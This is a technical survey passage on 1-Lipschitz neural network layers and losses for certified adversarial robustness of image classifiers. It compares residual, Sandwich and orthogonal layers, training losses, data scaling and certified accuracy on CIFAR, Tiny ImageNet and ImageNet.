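- the residual layer x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), where σ is ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid.

To see why, let V = WT^(−1/2). The condition is equivalent to ‖V‖ ≤ 1, which settles the linear case. The Jacobian of the residual layer is I − 2VDVᵀ, so its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 by the same argument as for the CPL. Each choice of T gives a pair of layers:

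| T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖² times the identity | Spectral normalisation | CPL |
| The identity, with WᵀW = I | Orthogonal layer | x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b) |
| Row sums of the absolute values of WᵀW | AOL | Residual version of AOL |

For M with both units active, the residual version of AOL has singular values 1 and 0.667, so it contracts slightly more than the CPL.

The condition also helps to explain AOL's name. Araujo and colleagues proved that AOL's T makes the rescaled matrix as close to orthogonal as possible among all T for which each diagonal entry of T − WᵀW is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The proof covers only the scaling of a given W, and the evidence that training moves W towards orthogonality is still experimental.

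Searching for a better T led them to the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), named after semidefinite programming. It is the residual layer with

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ,

where the qᵢ are extra trainable numbers, all positive. Setting them all to 1 gives the residual version of AOL. For M, the values q = (1, 1.618) make both entries of T equal to 2.618, which is ‖M‖², so SLL becomes the CPL without calculating a norm.

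Contrary to what Araujo and colleagues expected, the extra numbers cannot make the layer more expressive with ReLU, which they used in all their networks. Multiplying column i of W by qᵢ and then setting every q to 1 gives the same V. Since ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for positive c, the layer depends only on V and on a bias that training can adjust freely. With ReLU, SLL and the residual version of AOL therefore represent the same functions, and q can only change how training proceeds.

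The q values also caused an error in the published results. To avoid dividing by zero, the original code replaced qⱼ/qᵢ with qⱼ/(qᵢ + 10⁻⁶). If qᵢ falls to 10⁻⁶, unit i's entry in T is half its correct size, which doubles the unit's step. A single unit could then stretch its own direction by a factor of 3. Kai Hu, a researcher working on a related method, reported the problem, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected figures. A similar constant had caused the worst flaw in the GloRo code. In the corrected row below, each qᵢ is the exponential of a free parameter, so the added constant is unnecessary.

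| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, largest | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| SLL, largest, original code | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| SLL, largest, corrected | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |

In the original figures, SLL outperformed AOL at every radius. After the correction, SLL leads on CIFAR-10 only at 36/255, by less than one percentage point, and it uses 236 million parameters to AOL's 136 million. On CIFAR-100, SLL still leads at every radius, with 36.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 compared with 33.7% for AOL.

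### Sandwich layers

Araujo and colleagues also gave a more general condition, for layers of the form Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b). Taking H to be the identity leads back to the residual layers. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, solved the case H = 0, in which the layer has no skip connection but has a weight matrix on each side of the activation. Their Sandwich layer is

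√2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The Cayley transform for non-square matrices produces A and B from free parameters.

The proof of the bound uses the matrix C = [A B], whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. If D again holds the slopes of σ, the eigenvalues of CᵀDC lie between 0 and 1, so CᵀDC − ½I has norm at most ½. AᵀDB is an off-diagonal block of this matrix, and a block's norm cannot exceed that of the whole matrix, so AᵀDB also has norm at most ½. The layer's Jacobian is 2AᵀDB, because Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel, so its norm is at most 1.

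The two outer matrices of a Sandwich layer can each have norm 1.414, so the layer can build |x| from two ReLU units with its full slope, whereas a normalised network reaches only half that slope. If σ is the identity, the layer can represent every 1-Lipschitz linear map. If the transform takes M as its lower block, with zeros above it, the resulting layer has both singular values equal to 0.8 when all units are active, so it shrinks the plane equally in every direction.

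Wang and Manchester also proved that stacked Sandwich layers, with a scaling factor at each end, automatically satisfy the bound used in the semidefinite programming method for estimating Lipschitz constants, and that every ordinary feedforward network satisfying this bound can be written in this form. The method takes into account how neighbouring layers interact, and it gave nearly exact bounds on small digit classifiers. Earlier attempts to enforce its bound during training became too slow at around 1,000 neurons.

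They tested the tightness of the bound by fitting a function that jumps between 0 and 1, which a network can fit more closely with a steeper slope. The figures are the steepest slopes they found, as percentages of the maximum allowed.

| Layer | Lipschitz bound 1 | Lipschitz bound 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | 77.2 | 47.9 |
| Orthogonal | 74.1 | 64.5 |
| SLL | 99.9 | 67.9 |
| Sandwich | 99.9 | 94.0 |

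When the Sandwich network's Lipschitz bound was set to 1, the spectral norms of its weight matrices multiplied to 65.9. The network's maximum slope was close to 1, so using that product as the bound would have overestimated the slope by about 66 times.

On CIFAR-100, a Sandwich network with 26 million parameters certified 35.3% at 36/255, while the corrected SLL network with 41 million certified 34.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters certified 24.7%, while an SLL network with 1.1 billion certified 23.0%. That SLL figure comes from the faulty code, and the erratum gives no corrected figure for this dataset. Like Cayley layers, Sandwich convolutions work frequency by frequency, so they need matrix inversions in training and Fourier transforms at prediction time.

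*Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks* (Celledoni, Murari and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the constraint in another way, by allowing some layers to stretch distances if others compensate. In one experiment, the weights A are orthogonal and the activation σ has slope 1 or ½. The motion −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) then shrinks every distance by a factor of at least e^(t/2) in time t, while σ(Ax + b) stretches distances by at most e^t. The network therefore stays 1-Lipschitz if it contracts for two units of time for each unit of stretching. On a small task of classifying points in the plane, networks with both kinds of step had a median accuracy of 98% and a median total time of 1.84. Networks with only contracting steps reached 97.3% but needed a time of 19.82, so allowing stretching mainly reduced the total time.

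### The cost of losing length

Meunier and colleagues suspect that their certified radii are smaller than the true safe radii, because layers that can shrink distances may give the network a true Lipschitz constant below 1. Under attack at a radius of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, CPL-S was over 10 percentage points more accurate than a 10-layer SOC network, a far larger lead than it had in certified accuracy. But the attack used only ten steps, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

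Other evidence suggests that the drawback is modest. In the curve-fitting test with a bound of 1, SLL used almost all of the permitted slope, while orthogonal layers used only three quarters. Under AutoAttack at 36/255, the largest SLL network from the original experiments classified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, 5.5 points more than the corrected version certifies. The gap was 6.0 points for the Cayley network on KWLarge, although the two networks differ in size and training. Prach and Lampert later compared activations and also found that CPL and orthogonal convolutions performed almost equally well.

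Residual layers can also become orthogonal without being constrained to. With ReLU, if the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, the Jacobian I − 2VDVᵀ reverses the directions of the active units and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged, so it preserves length whichever units are active. *LipNeXt* reports that training brings several of these layers close to orthogonality, and this may be how it happens. The columns can all be perpendicular only if the layer has no more hidden units than inputs, since a space cannot have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions.

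## How are 1-Lipschitz networks trained to give large margins?

A Lipschitz bound of 1 does not guarantee a margin. A network that gives every class the same score is 1-Lipschitz but certifies no predictions. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so a radius of 0.25 requires the correct class's score to exceed every other score by at least 0.354. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An unconstrained 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a margin of only 0.34 but certifies a radius of about 0.24. Training cannot enlarge a 1-Lipschitz network's margin by scaling up the weights, so the choice of loss function matters far more than in an ordinary network.

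### Where cross-entropy stops

The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. It converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each class's probability proportional to e^(score/t), and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The number t is the temperature, usually 1. For two classes and a margin M, multiplying the loss by t gives

t · log(1 + e^(−M/t)).

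This loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^(M/t)) as the margin M grows. The rate is close to 1 for a badly misclassified image, ½ at a margin of zero and 0.018 at a margin of 4t. Beyond a few multiples of t, a larger margin barely lowers the loss, so training does little to increase it.

In an unconstrained network the temperature matters little, because training can make all the scores larger. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove that if the cross-entropy on a training set with at least two classes tends to zero, the network's Lipschitz constant tends to infinity. This happens because the scores of two images with different labels move infinitely far apart while the distance between the images stays fixed. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about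 99%.

In a 1-Lipschitz network the scores cannot grow like this, so t determines which images influence training. With t = 1/64, the slope is just 0.002 at a margin of 0.1, although that margin certifies a radius of only 0.07. With t = 1, the slope is 0.55 at a margin of −0.2 and 0.31 at 0.8. A misclassified image at −0.2 then has less than twice the influence of a correctly classified one at 0.8, and the network may leave difficult images misclassified while it widens the margins of easy ones.

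### Losses with a target margin

The hinge loss sets the target explicitly:

max(0, m − M), with m = √2 · ε for a target radius ε.

Tsuzuku and colleagues used a smooth relative of it, to which Prach and Lampert added a temperature. If s is the vector of scores and e_y has a 1 for the correct class y and zeros elsewhere, their loss is

t · cross-entropy(softmax((s − u·e_y)/t), y).

During training, the offset u is subtracted from the correct class's logit, so that logit must exceed the others by about u before the loss becomes small. For two classes the loss is t · log(1 + e^((u−M)/t)), where M is the correct class's logit minus the other's, before the offset is subtracted.

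The logit-annealing loss, which Lai and colleagues designed for their BRO networks, multiplies this offset cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset is applied. This factor shrinks quickly once an image's margin exceeds the target. Brau and colleagues describe its purpose as saving the network's capacity for images that still need a larger margin.

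The table gives the slope of each loss at five margins, again for two classes. The target radius is 0.25, so m and u are both 0.354. The last two columns use t = 1/16, and the annealing column uses β = 5.

| Margin | Certified radius | Cross-entropy, t = 1 | Cross-entropy, t = 1/64 | Hinge | Offset cross-entropy | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | none | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
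| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The hinge loss has the same slope for every image whose margin is below the target. The slope of offset cross-entropy is nearly constant for these images but shrinks gradually as the margin grows, and the loss still widens a margin of 0.5 slightly. Logit annealing has its largest slope at a margin of 0.1, where the prediction is correct but the certified radius is too small.

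GloRo builds the target into the network's output instead. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary network and calculate a Lipschitz bound Kᵢ for each score during training. If j is the predicted class, they add one more score,

s_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (sᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε).

An extra class, ⊥, means "not certified". It gets the highest score whenever a perturbation of size at most ε might change the predicted class. The network is trained with plain cross-entropy on all the scores, and ⊥ is never the correct label. The loss includes the network's Lipschitz bounds, so it rises if the network is steeper than necessary. For a 1-Lipschitz network, √2 can replace Kᵢ + Kⱼ, the bound on how fast the difference between scores i and j can change.

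For the images in the table, with t = 1, this loss has a slope of 0.69 at a margin of 0.1 but only 0.34 at −0.2. When the prediction is wrong and the correct class comes second, the extra score rises with the correct class's score, which weakens the correction. Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss that adds ordinary cross-entropy on the original scores to λ times a measure of how much the probabilities change when ⊥ is included.

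GloRo is good evidence that the loss matters. It has no orthogonal layers, yet Prach and Lampert list a GloRo network with 77.0% clean and 58.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, compared with 72.2% and 58.3% for the original BCOP network. However, GloRo's norm estimates came from code with the flaws described earlier.

EMMA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each rival its own offset:

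−log(e^(s_y) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ + mⱼ)), with m_y = 0.

According to Brau and colleagues, the offsets depend on which class is currently the runner-up for each image. Training therefore focuses on the margin over that class instead of requiring the same margin over every other class.

### How large should the target be?

Prach and Lampert tried the smaller target for AOL, mentioned in the previous section, as part of a wider experiment on CIFAR-10, in which they trained their smallest network with five different offsets u and scaled t in proportion. The first column gives the radius that a margin of u would certify, and the other figures are percentages.

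| Target radius | t | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

The layers are the same in every row, yet certified accuracy at 108/255 ranges from 3.3% to 47.9%, a much wider spread than between any two types of layer in the earlier comparisons. Any comparison of two layers therefore needs the same loss settings for both, or settings tuned separately for each. The best target is larger than the radius being tested. A target of 1/4 works best at radius 36/255 (about 0.141), and a target of 4 works best at radius 1. A target of 16 is too large for any of these radii.

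### Can a 1-Lipschitz network draw any boundary?

Clean accuracy falls in every row with a larger target, and many researchers have blamed the Lipschitz constraint for such losses. Béthune and colleagues argue that the constraint does not limit which decision boundaries a classifier can have. Dividing any trained network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions.

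That network may have tiny margins, so they also give a better construction. Take any two-class classifier whose two regions are closed sets, and let f(x) be the signed distance from x to the decision boundary. If two points are on the same side, the triangle inequality shows that their values of f differ by at most the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses the boundary, so its length is at least the sum of their distances to the boundary. So f is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificates are exact.

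Anil and colleagues' theorem implies that a MaxMin network with the theorem's row limits can classify every point correctly if the classes are some positive distance apart. The theorem does not cover the orthogonal networks that people train in practice, so Béthune and colleagues tested those. One network learned the boundary of a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve, from a grid of 160,000 points. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels.

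Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier certifies a finite set of points at radius ε using a separate local Lipschitz bound around each point, then some other classifier certifies the same points using a single global bound. Points with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, so the second classifier can place its boundary halfway between them and use the distance to it as the score. They add that training may not find such a classifier, and that the calculated bound may be much looser than the true Lipschitz constant.

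### Why the networks underfit anyway

Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the default value of the temperature t. When the scores are small compared with t, cross-entropy is almost linear, and minimising it amounts to maximising the average margin. The discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN is trained to solve the same problem, and the solution can be a very poor classifier.

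Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with 20 points of one class at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and 20 points of the other at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The function with the best average margin rises by 3 from each point of the first class to the next point of the second. It can fall by at most 1 before the next pair, so it climbs overall from left to right, and no single threshold separates the classes. The best threshold classifies 22 of the 40 points correctly. (They put the limit at 21, but they overlook a function that falls by the full 1 between pairs.) With more points, the accuracy approaches 50%.

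To control the balance, they recommend tuning the temperature or using the hinge–Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss from earlier work, which for a label y of 1 or −1 is

−y·f(x) + α · max(0, m − y·f(x)).

With α = 0, the loss maximises the average margin, and with a very large α it behaves like the hinge loss. In small convolutional networks with about 400,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, varying the settings of each of three losses produced a range of compromises between accuracy and robustness. With the settings tuned for accuracy, a small network reached 88.2% accuracy on validation images without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout.

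A second experiment varied the amount of data from 2% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. At high temperatures, training and validation accuracy were close together but stopped improving early, which is underfitting. At low temperatures the network fitted the training images much better and needed more of them to close the gap. (Béthune and colleagues write the temperature as a factor τ = 1/t that multiplies the scores, so their "small τ" is a high temperature.)

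This answers the question better for clean accuracy than for certified accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) tested directly whether 1-Lipschitz networks have the capacity to fit CIFAR-10 with large margins. They trained a convolutional CPL network and a fully connected AOL network for 3,000 passes without data augmentation, using an offset of √2. Both networks fitted the training set robustly, and the AOL network certified almost every training image even at radius 1. Both did much worse on test images at every radius. In another run, with augmentation, a CPL network certified 93% of training images at radius 36/255 but only 62% of test images.

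So these networks can represent a robust solution for the training images, and most of the loss in certified accuracy comes from failure to generalise. Capacity may still matter in practice, since the networks overfitted only after a very long training run, and larger networks have reached higher certified accuracy in other experiments. Prach and Lampert expect larger models to become useful as datasets grow.

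Béthune and colleagues prove that a two-class 1-Lipschitz classifier that abstains whenever the absolute value of its score is below m needs only a finite number of examples to generalise, whatever its architecture. They conclude that such networks can be arbitrarily large without a risk of overfitting. But their bound on the complexity of these classifiers grows as (3/m)ⁿ for inputs with n coordinates. CIFAR-10 images have n = 3,072, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for 50,000 examples.

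### What has to change in the architecture

Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated over a batch of images. After training, both are constants, so the layer is linear, but it multiplies a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 by 10. Leino and colleagues point to a method by Gouk and colleagues that includes this factor in the Lipschitz bound. Networks with a fixed bound of 1 usually leave the layer out.

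Pooling layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, can break the 1-Lipschitz bound if their windows overlap too much. Taking the maximum over separate 2×2 blocks is 1-Lipschitz. With 3×3 windows that move two pixels at a time, one pixel can be the maximum of four windows, so the layer's constant can reach 2. Averaging over separate 2×2 blocks has norm ½, so the network can double the result and stay within the bound. Many certified networks avoid pooling and instead move each block of pixels into extra channels, which loses no information. Residual connections need weights that add up to 1, or a branch built like a convex potential layer.

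If the last layer's matrix is orthogonal, the weight rows of all classes are perpendicular, even for similar classes such as two breeds of dog. Singla, Singla and Feizi relaxed this constraint with last-layer normalisation, which scales each row to length 1 but doesn't require the rows to be perpendicular. Every score is still 1-Lipschitz. The certified radius against each rival class is then the predicted class's lead over it divided by the length of the difference between their two rows, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' second formula.

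If M is the last layer, normalising its rows gives (0.707, 0.707) and (0, 1). The normalised matrix has norm 1.307, so the standard formula would divide the margin by √2 × 1.307 = 1.848. Dividing instead by the length of the difference between the rows, 0.765, gives a radius 2.4 times as large. If the rows pointed in opposite directions, this length would be 2.

Prach and Lampert tested whether all these architectural changes explain the poor generalisation. They built one network from 1-Lipschitz layers and trained it with the loss

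cross-entropy(softmax(s/(std(s) + t) − e_y), y),

where std(s) is the standard deviation of the scores and t now controls the trade-off. With t = 0, the loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so training has no reason to make them large. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and certified nothing at 36/255. With t = 1/10, the same architecture reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. Normalising the scores inside the loss replaced batch normalisation, and the network itself stayed the same. They also found that the starting weights matter: an initialisation near the identity suits certified training, while ordinary accuracy needs some randomness.

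### How much more data would help?

To measure the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They kept computation constant by making k times as many passes over a subset 1/k the size of the full training set. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255. At that rate, 20 more points would take 16 times as many images, but the rate can't continue indefinitely. On MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high, the gains shrank as the training set grew. More computation on the same images helped much less than more data.

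The convolutional and fully connected networks also reached very similar certified accuracy after long training, whereas in ordinary classification convolutions have a large advantage because they treat all parts of the image alike.

Prach and Lampert use a constructed example to explain the need for data. Each input has d coordinates, and all but the last are randomly set to 1 or −1. An arbitrary rule assigns a label of 1 or −1 to every combination of these random coordinates. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the last coordinate and is always right. A robust classifier can't use that coordinate, because a tiny perturbation erases the information, so it must learn the rule from examples. With n training examples and d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7, the training set covers at most 1/64 of the combinations. Any learning method then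 has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over all possible rules, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 shares some of this behaviour, although real images have far more structure than an arbitrary rule. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained networks on images rebuilt from only some of the components.

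| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The components after the first 512 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of test images from them. A certified network can't use such faint signals. The strongest 16 components are large enough to certify, but what a network learns from them generalises poorly.

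No more real CIFAR-10 images are available, so researchers generate extra ones with diffusion models. Brau and colleagues report that such images raise certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of one million generated images and found that the earlier trend continued at first, but the gains shrank when the network stayed the same size. They cite a more carefully designed network by Hu and colleagues that reached 78.1% certified accuracy with a million extra images. The model that filtered those images was trained on 940 million images, so the result relied on much more data in total.

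Generated data may not be enough on its own. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 28 independent ways, and that it would take at least 10³¹ training images for a test image to typically have one within a distance of about 1. This figure applies to a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image, and a network that learns more general features should need far fewer.

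## How much accuracy do these networks certify?

At radius 36/255, LipNeXt networks certify 81.7% of test images on CIFAR-10, 55.2% on CIFAR-100, 35.0% on Tiny ImageNet and 41.2% on ImageNet. These are the highest scores that *LipNeXt* lists for any 1-Lipschitz network. LipNeXt is also the newest construction in Brau and colleagues' 2026 tutorial. The original BCOP network of 2019 certified 58.2% on CIFAR-10. Much of the progress since then comes from generated training images and larger networks, and less from better layers.

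### What a radius of 36/255 covers

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which networks usually scale to lie between 0 and 1, so one grey level is 1/255. If a perturbation changes every value by the same amount c, its ℓ2 length is c√3,072, or about 55.4c. A radius of 36/255 therefore allows a uniform change of 36/55.4 = 0.65 grey levels, so making the whole image one level brighter exceeds it. The radius covers a change of 36 levels in one value, or of one level in any 1,296 values.

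The same radius covers a smaller uniform change on a larger image, because the change is spread over more values. The table gives the largest uniform change covered, in grey levels per value.

| Radius | 32 × 32 (CIFAR) | 64 × 64 (Tiny ImageNet) | 224 × 224 (a common size for ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 72/255 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 108/255 | 1.95 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
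| 1 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.66 |

Measured this way, a radius of 1 on ImageNet is about as demanding as 36/255 on CIFAR.

Many changes that people would consider harmless lie far outside these radii. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73. If an image is black on the left and white on the right, moving the border sideways by one pixel flips 32 pixels between black and white, a change of length 9.8. The certificate therefore doesn't cover small rotations, shifts or stickers, though the network may well handle them correctly.

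### Seven layers with equal training time

Published scores for different layers usually come from networks of different sizes with different losses and training times. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences. They put seven layers (AOL, BCOP, Cayley, CPL, LOT, SLL and SOC) into the same convolutional architecture with MaxMin activations and trained all of them with the offset cross-entropy loss. The target radius in the loss was twice the tested radius of 36/255. For each layer, they chose the learning rate and weight decay from 16 random settings by certified accuracy on held-out training images.

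They fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 processor, instead of fixing the number of passes through the data, so networks with slower layers got fewer passes. They trained networks of four sizes, from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters. Each certified accuracy in the table is the best over these sizes, in per cent. The second column shows how many passes through CIFAR a network with about 25 million parameters completes in two hours.

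| Layer | Passes in 2 h | CIFAR-10, 2 h | CIFAR-10, 10 h | CIFAR-10, 24 h | CIFAR-100, 24 h | Tiny ImageNet, 24 h | Imagenette, 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 201 | 60.3 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 522 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 11 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 353 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 367 | 57.9 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
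| BCOP | 94 | 57.9 | 59.9 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 70 | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

The best method depends on the dataset and the time available. On both CIFAR datasets, CPL led after 2 hours and SOC after 10 and 24 hours. LOT led on Tiny ImageNet at every time limit, though only by 0.1 points after 2 hours. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with 256 × 256 crops, CPL led throughout. Certified accuracies on Imagenette are high because the classes are easy to distinguish and the radius is tiny for such large images.

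Larger networks need longer training to benefit from their size. The largest SLL network reached a certified accuracy of 38.9% on CIFAR-10 after 2 hours of training and 62.3% after 24 hours. Even with 24 hours of training, the second-largest size was often the best.

Cayley and LOT layers need a lot of memory because they store a matrix for every frequency, and the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes. CPL trains slightly more slowly than an ordinary convolution, while SOC takes about three times as long. At prediction time, AOL and BCOP add no computation, while CPL, SLL and SOC need extra convolutions. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL as the best overall compromise, SOC when time and hardware are plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when fast prediction is essential.

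“1-Lipschitz Layers Compared” (2024) suggests that how easily a layer can act as the identity may matter most for certified accuracy. CPL, SLL and SOC can do so through a built-in skip connection. AOL and LOT at least start out as the identity, while BCOP and Cayley do neither. The paper's technical appendix offers a possible mechanism. No 1-Lipschitz layer can increase the mean squared distance between the representations of different images and their average, and MaxMin tends to reduce it when it alternates with layers far from the identity. If the final scores barely differ between images, the margins are small.

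The table only partly fits this explanation. LOT beats SLL on all three datasets where both have 24-hour results, and SLL does no better than Cayley on CIFAR-100. The results are clearer evidence against two other explanations. Layers that can shrink distances did not do systematically worse than orthogonal ones, and slow layers did not always rank low, since LOT came third on CIFAR-10 with very few passes.

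The comparison is limited to one radius, and its loss settings suit that radius. It leaves out Sandwich layers because their gradients almost vanished in this architecture, shrinking from 0.18 at the last layer to about 0.0000003 at the first. Wang and Manchester had trained such layers successfully in other networks, so the problem may be a poor match with this architecture rather than a defect in the layer. Some training runs also failed, including one CPL network that ended at 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is chance level.

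This ranking predates the methods of 2025 and 2026, and its gaps are modest. On CIFAR-10, the best layer beats the worst by 5.2 points after 24 hours of training. Prach and Lampert later suggested that, because such different methods score similarly, something more fundamental than the choice of layer limits these networks.

### The scores of BRO and LipNeXt

The next table gives the scores *LipNeXt* lists for its own networks and for the block-reflector (BRO) networks of Lai and colleagues. "Generated" means training included extra images from a diffusion model. The last four columns give certified accuracy in per cent at each radius.

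| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRO | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | BRO | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 | – |
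| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | BRO | 68M | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | BRO | 68M | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
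| Tiny ImageNet | BRO | 75M | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet | BRO | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | BRO | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
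| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | LipNeXt | 1B | no | 40.2 | – | – | – | 21.1 |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

At similar size and trained without generated images, LipNeXt certifies 0.6 points more than BRO on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, 1.1 more on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 more on Tiny ImageNet. Its clean accuracy is slightly lower on both CIFAR datasets. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, both LipNeXt networks trained without generated images certify less than two older networks, the largest AOL network (49.0%) and the corrected SLL network (47.1%). Both older networks have much lower clean accuracy.

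Oddly, the accuracy of the largest CIFAR-100 network falls by 8.4 points between radius zero and 36/255, then by 16.0 points between 36/255 and 72/255. For BRO with generated images, the same two drops are 12.5 and 11.4 points. The larger second drop is possible, but the 55.2% figure is worth checking independently.

### Do the gains continue to two billion parameters?

*LipNeXt* claims that certified accuracy keeps rising with model size instead of levelling off, as it did in earlier networks. The main evidence comes from a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. Widening a 32-layer network four times, roughly doubling its parameter count each time, took it from about 64 million parameters to one billion. Certified accuracy rose steadily from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%, a gain of nearly two points per doubling.

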